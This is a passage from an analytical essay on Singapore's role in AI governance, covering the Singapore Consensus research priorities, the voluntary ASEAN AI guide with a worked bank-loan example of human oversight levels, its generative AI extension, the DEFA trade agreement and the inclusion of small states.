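China does not belong to the network, so the most technical part of Singapore's cooperation leaves out one of the two leading AI powers. Singapore deals with China separately, through a Digital Policy Dialogue. In July 2025, an interviewer asked Teo whether Singapore could remain a kind of Switzerland of Asia. According to MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025), she replied that Singapore follows its own interests and talks to both the United States and China. She said the two dialogues "cover different areas", and gave as examples the crosswalk between Singapore's and America's frameworks, and watching and learning from how Chinese industry applies AI.

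Those are quite different levels of cooperation. Teo did not mention any joint test with China or any matching of Chinese rules to Singapore's. The dialogue may well help each government understand the other, but it hasn't visibly given American and Chinese officials anything to agree on.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for making AI safe, is better evidence for a bridge. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft. The committee behind it included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The committee revised the text after several rounds of comments, keeping to points the researchers broadly agreed on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists two officials from Leong's ministry as contributors,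 but not Leong himself.

The document divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It argues that rivals can cooperate because some safety knowledge gives nobody much of a competitive edge. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, since a crash is bad for both. Rivals in AI could share methods for measuring risk in the same way.

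Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write it, thought the Paris summit had given the false impression that people disagree about AI safety. In an interview with Euronews (2025), he called Singapore's government "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". But that agreement was between researchers, who took part as individuals and did not commit their employers or governments.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, after Leong had moved to defence. The revised text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. A Chinese state research academy took part, but the list includes nobody from the American government's AI centre. The new version makes society's ability to withstand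 AI failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, whereas the 2025 text treated it as part of control. It also adds a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

Getting these people to agree on a text is an achievement for the host, but it is little evidence of whether Washington and Beijing would accept limits on their own developers. Bengio and colleagues call the Consensus "not a policy document" and argue that sharing research priorities often helps everyone "at little to no competitive cost". A limit on training or releasing a powerful model would put a country at a competitive disadvantage, and each government would have to trust the other to accept it too. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that a lack of incentives is at least as much of a problem as a lack of research.

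A defender of the Consensus can reply that governments need shared terms and working tests before they can negotiate limits, and should have these ready early. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials support this view by calling the Consensus a common language for international cooperation. Teo supported the point about timing at the 2026 meeting, saying that the previous year's work had proved unexpectedly timely as interest in safety returned (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The argument is plausible, but it describes preparation for an agreement that the two powers have yet to make.

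Harjani objects that Singapore wants to stay open to both the United States and China, but is finding this harder. Both countries see AI as a way to prevail over the other, he argues, and they are increasingly restricting access to their technology. The American centre that once helped lead the joint tests now includes competition with China among its priorities, which is consistent with his argument.

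At the India summit in February 2026, Teo called Singapore a "trusted node", a more modest role than a bridge. She meant a place where foreign companies can offer their most advanced technology without fear of misuse. She said that Singapore keeps this trust by acting consistently and on principle, and that its choices will sometimes suit one country and sometimes another. This role mainly protects Singapore's own access to technology. It doesn't require the United States and China to agree, but each must keep tolerating Singapore's ties with the other. If either made exclusive loyalty a condition of access, Singapore would have to choose between them, however well it had behaved.

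On another panel that day, she compared AI to aviation. Singapore makes no airliners, but it runs a major airport and so has to care how others build and maintain them (Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Leong makes a similar argument about technology from abroad. Aviation has safeguards that AI lacks, since aviation authorities certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and Singapore can rely on binding international standards for the aircraft that land there.

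Teo wanted cooperation in Southeast Asia to start with cyberattacks and with harms that ministers already hear about from voters, such as abusive AI-generated images. She warned that if the discussion felt too theoretical, her counterparts would lose interest before they had built anything together.

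## The ASEAN guide and the effort to include smaller states

When Teo gave that warning in February 2026, Southeast Asian governments had already had a common text on AI for two years, the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in Singapore on 2 February 2024.

### How the guide came about

ASEAN's digital plan through 2025 called for regional guidance on good AI practice. Lee and Nur Syahidah wrote in ETHOS that Singapore led the work, but they don't say which officials drafted the guide. ASEAN's digital ministers approved it at their annual meeting, which Singapore hosted. The guide was already in place when Timor-Leste became ASEAN's eleventh member in October 2025.

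Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported in October 2023 that Meta, IBM and Google had received a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide for comment. That summer, EU officials had visited a dozen Asian countries to win support for stricter rules like the EU's AI Act, according to DW's *AI regulations*. Reuters called ASEAN's approach business-friendly and a setback for the EU's campaign. The draft already took this approach when the companies received it, so their comments on it can't explain the choice, but earlier lobbying might.

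An academic commentary, LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024), concluded that the ASEAN guide serves the region's development without aligning with any global power. The drafters consulted European and UN texts on AI ethics as well as Singapore's. But ASEAN's position on whether the rules should be binding was much closer to the companies' than to the EU's.

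### What companies and governments should do

The guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend, and leaves out military uses. ASEAN (2024) sets out seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. It then turns them into advice on four areas of company practice:

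- **Internal governance:** decide who is responsible for AI, train them, and send risky projects to senior staff or an ethics board. A small company can use a simpler arrangement.
- **Human involvement:** assess how much harm a system could do, and decide how closely people must control it.
- **Operations management:** check the data for bias, test the system before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.
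- **Communication:** tell people when a system uses AI, explain its decisions and give them a way to complain.

The guide recommends that governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools for responsible AI and teach the public about the technology. None of these five recommendations involves passing an AI law or appointing a regulator. For the region, ASEAN proposed a working group on AI governance, a collection of case studies and an extension of the guide to generative AI.

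### What the guide takes from Singapore

The four areas come from the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first published in 2019. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a short summary of the second edition, gives them the same names in the same order.

The ASEAN guide takes its grid for weighing harm and its three levels of human control from PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Both documents explain in nearly identical words that the meaning of harm varies by sector, and both use the example of a stock-picking algorithm that could make markets more volatile if too many investors followed it. ASEAN adapted the questionnaire at the back of its guide from another PDPC document, and three of the guide's six case studies are Singaporean.

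Singapore had less influence on the guide's principles. PDPC's framework had only two: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. ASEAN also expanded the passage on human control, adding a warning about staff who approve a system's output out of habit.

The ASEAN guide is much better evidence of Singaporean influence than the crosswalks with NIST, because Singapore's neighbours adopted its wording in the guide, while IMDA adopted some American wording in the crosswalks. The guide supports Leong's case for joining rule-making early, at least for voluntary texts in a region where few governments had their own framework to offer.

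### A bank decides who gets a loan

Suppose a bank uses one AI model to score applications for two products, an instalment plan for buying a phone and a loan to keep a small shop open. Under the guide, the bank should rate the severity and likelihood of harm from a bad decision for each product, then choose one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a loan officer makes each decision, using the model's output only as advice. With a human over the loop, the model makes the decisions while staff watch and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the model makes the decisions and nobody can override them.

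Wrongly refusing someone a phone plan does little harm, because they can save up or try another lender. If such mistakes are also rare, the system is "minimal risk" and can run with very little human intervention, though the bank should still be open about using it.

Wrongly refusing a shopkeeper a loan could close the shop permanently. ASEAN tells companies to consider people's livelihoods and whether the harm is reversible, so the severity is high. The likelihood is harder to rate. If 20,000 creditworthy shopkeepers apply and the model wrongly refuses 1% of them, the rate sounds low, but 200 people don't get a loan they should have had. ASEAN also wants companies to consider the number of people affected, but it sets no threshold for "high" or "low".

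Even if the bank rates the harm as high in severity and low in probability, the guide gives conflicting guidance on how much human control the system needs. It defines high-risk systems as those with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm, and these need close human control. But its specific advice to put a human in the loop is for systems where both are high. One bank could therefore have an officer decide every shop loan while another let the model decide under supervision, and both could claim to have followed the guide.

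Oddly, the "and/or" would also make the phone plan high risk if the model often made mistakes, however little each mistake mattered. Singapore's framework avoids this in its example of an online shop that recommends food. The system can run without human intervention because the severity of harm is low, whether bad recommendations are common or rare. ASEAN may simply have worded its definition loosely.

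Putting an officer in charge doesn't guarantee that mistakes are caught either. If the model is right about 97 applicants in 100, an officer can get used to agreeing with it and miss the three it gets wrong. ASEAN therefore wants the officer to understand what produced the score and take time to assess it. The bank could check this by recording how often officers overrule the model and whether they were right to.

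Afterwards, the bank should be able to explain a refusal. One of ASEAN's sample explanations is that the applicant would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. Applicants should also be able to correct wrong personal data and have a person review any fully automated decision that seriously affects them.

A shopkeeper can't enforce any of this through the guide. If the bank offers no review, she has to rely on national law. ASEAN names six members with data protection laws or decrees: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Such a law might help her correct a false record of an unpaid debt, but the correction wouldn't necessarily make the bank reconsider her loan.

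### The expansion to generative AI

ASEAN published the extension at its digital ministers' meeting in January 2025. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that the extension, like the first guide, was voluntary. It deals with six risks that the first guide already listed: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias.

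Singapore's influence is again easy to see. ASEAN (2025) organises its recommendations under the same nine headings as Singapore's own framework for generative AI, from accountability and data to incident reporting and "AI for Public Good". ASEAN also drew on American, European and Chinese government documents, as well as papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft. It sought advice from experts at the consulting firm Accenture, whose internal AI programme is one of the guide's four case studies.

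The extension is much less useful to a company than the original. A bank that wanted to have a chatbot handle loan enquiries would find the issues described but no procedure to follow. The recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level, and expressly not for national governments. Most of the recommendations propose further work. For example, ASEAN could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a developer should disclose to the businesses that use its model.

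ASEAN also added a short section on "frontier" risks, including help with biological weapons, effective cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. ASEAN described these as long-term risks that were not yet widespread in the region. Its judgement on cyberattacks was soon out of date, as Leong's warning to defence officials eighteen months later shows.

### Could ASEAN have agreed on anything stricter?

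ASEAN presents the guide's light touch as a strength. The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* makes this point in its title, and ASEAN (2024) also called the guide business-friendly in a July bulletin for businesses. But as the shopkeeper's case shows, companies that already behave well get useful advice, while those that don't, which are the most likely to harm someone, can ignore it.

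The usual defence of the guide's light touch is that ASEAN's members are too different for a common law. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the approach partly to differences in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argued in the National Law Review that guidance suits a diverse region where many markets are still at an early stage. Both organisations have clients or members who benefit from lighter rules, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A rule requiring every bank to have its model audited would achieve little in a country with no auditors, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, any government could have blocked it.

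Still, this is an argument against one demanding code for everyone, and ASEAN had less demanding options. Members could have agreed on a single binding duty, such as telling people when AI has refused them a loan, and given poorer states longer to introduce it. The differences between members don't explain why the guide doesn't even recommend such a law to governments that could enforce one.

Vietnam has since gone further than the guide. Its National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. This doesn't conflict with the guide, which leaves national law unchanged. But companies that work across the region now have to comply with Vietnam's law whether or not they follow the guide, which makes common regional practice harder to achieve. Vietnam's law also weakens the idea that binding AI law is only for countries as rich as those in the EU.

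There is little evidence that companies have adopted the guide. The six organisations in its case studies had set up their practices before the ministers endorsed the guide, so the case studies show that the advice is workable but not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The same is true of most of the examples in the extension. Accenture started its programme in 2022, and the Vietnamese company VinAI released its language model in 2023.

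The guide suggests Singapore's AI Verify to companies across the region. The extension features Project Moonshot, another Singaporean testing tool, and proposes that ASEAN agree on a list of preferred testing tools. This is valuable publicity, and a regional list could give companies a reason to use the tools. But there are no good figures on how many organisations in other member states use them.

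### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

On 14 November 2026, in Manila, ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding agreement that sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that negotiations began in September 2023 and that the agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027.

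DEFA deals with the differences between members by letting those that are ready start a project and others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. The same method could work for AI rules. For example, three or four governments could accept each other's test reports without waiting for the rest.

This doesn't make the AI guide law. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, described the AI part as a framework for cooperation on ethical development in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025). A duty to cooperate falls on governments and wouldn't by itself give the shopkeeper a right to a review. Gan's examples of early projects were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, all of which are easier to agree on than AI.

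JETRO also noted that DEFA protects companies from having to disclose their source code. This could hinder AI oversight, depending on the exceptions. A regulator that suspects a loan model of discrimination can learn a lot by testing it from outside, but may sometimes need to see how it works.

Singapore takes over from the Philippines as ASEAN chair in 2027. Gan said its economic priorities would be closer integration within ASEAN and more cooperation with outside partners. Teo said Singapore would try to align the region's approaches to AI governance, with a focus on cross-border data flows and smaller firms, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). A chair can set the agenda and push for a result, but it can't overrule another member. "Aligning" could mean anything from sharing a definition of an AI incident to accepting each other's tests, and of these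 two, only accepting each other's tests would save a small firm much work.

### What "inclusive" means in practice

Singapore makes a similar effort among small countries worldwide. At the United Nations, it convenes the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that added digital issues to its work in 2022. Singapore and Rwanda produced the AI Playbook for Small States through the forum and launched it in September 2024. Lee and Nur Syahidah describe it in ETHOS as a collection of good practices and strategies for using AI and handling problems of governance, resources and social effects.

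A playbook like this can help a country that has only a handful of AI specialists and can't write everything from scratch. Advice from Rwanda may also fit that country's budget better than advice from Washington or Brussels. But the playbook mainly helps governments manage technology that others have built, and it puts no obligation on the companies that built it.

The forum has more potential as a political group. Its 108 members are a majority of the UN's 193 and could win an ordinary General Assembly vote together, but they have no duty to vote as a group, and their interests differ. A General Assembly resolution also wouldn't bind an American or Chinese AI company. Small states' influence at the UN is mostly over the wording of global principles.

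Singapore had a representative on the UN's advisory body on AI, whose recommendations fed into the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. It also hosted the only meeting the body held outside UN headquarters. This work is closer to rule-making than the playbook is, but Singapore's seat doesn't give the forum's other 107 members a say.

In July 2026, Teo spoke in a session on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. She said countries need reliable infrastructure, good data and people who know how to use AI, and that nobody will use a technology they don't trust. She mentioned Singapore's work with international standards bodies on testing generative AI. She hoped the dialogue could help each country build its own abilities, and said the benefits of AI should go to "the many and not the few".

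Inclusion in this sense means that more countries can use AI safely and profit from it. Teo did not propose a new way for small states to take part in decisions about advanced models, such as helping to set the tests a developer must run before release. That may have been realistic, since she had a few minutes in a session about spreading AI's benefits, and the countries where the developers are based would have to agree to any such role. But it leaves most small states adapting rules and products from elsewhere.

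Some people in the region see this as an advantage. Zee Kin Yeong, the head of the Singapore Academy of Law, told Gordon (2024) that principles for responsible AI are now fairly consistent around the world, which makes it easier for Southeast Asian governments to use other countries' rules as a template. Copying rules takes little work and helps exporters. But those rules reflect the problems their drafters had in mind, and few drafters were thinking about chatbots in Khmer or Lao.

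Small states may have their best chance of shaping the rules themselves in the area of language. ASEAN's extension proposes common tests that reflect Southeast Asian languages, cultures and values. The weaknesses that Singapore and its partners found in their joint language tests show why such tests are needed. People in the region know better than a developer in California what a dangerous or insulting answer looks like in Thai. If large customers asked for results on these tests, Southeast Asian governments would have some influence over the models without passing a law. In January 2025 ASEAN listed the tests only as something to explore, and Singapore could take them up as chair.
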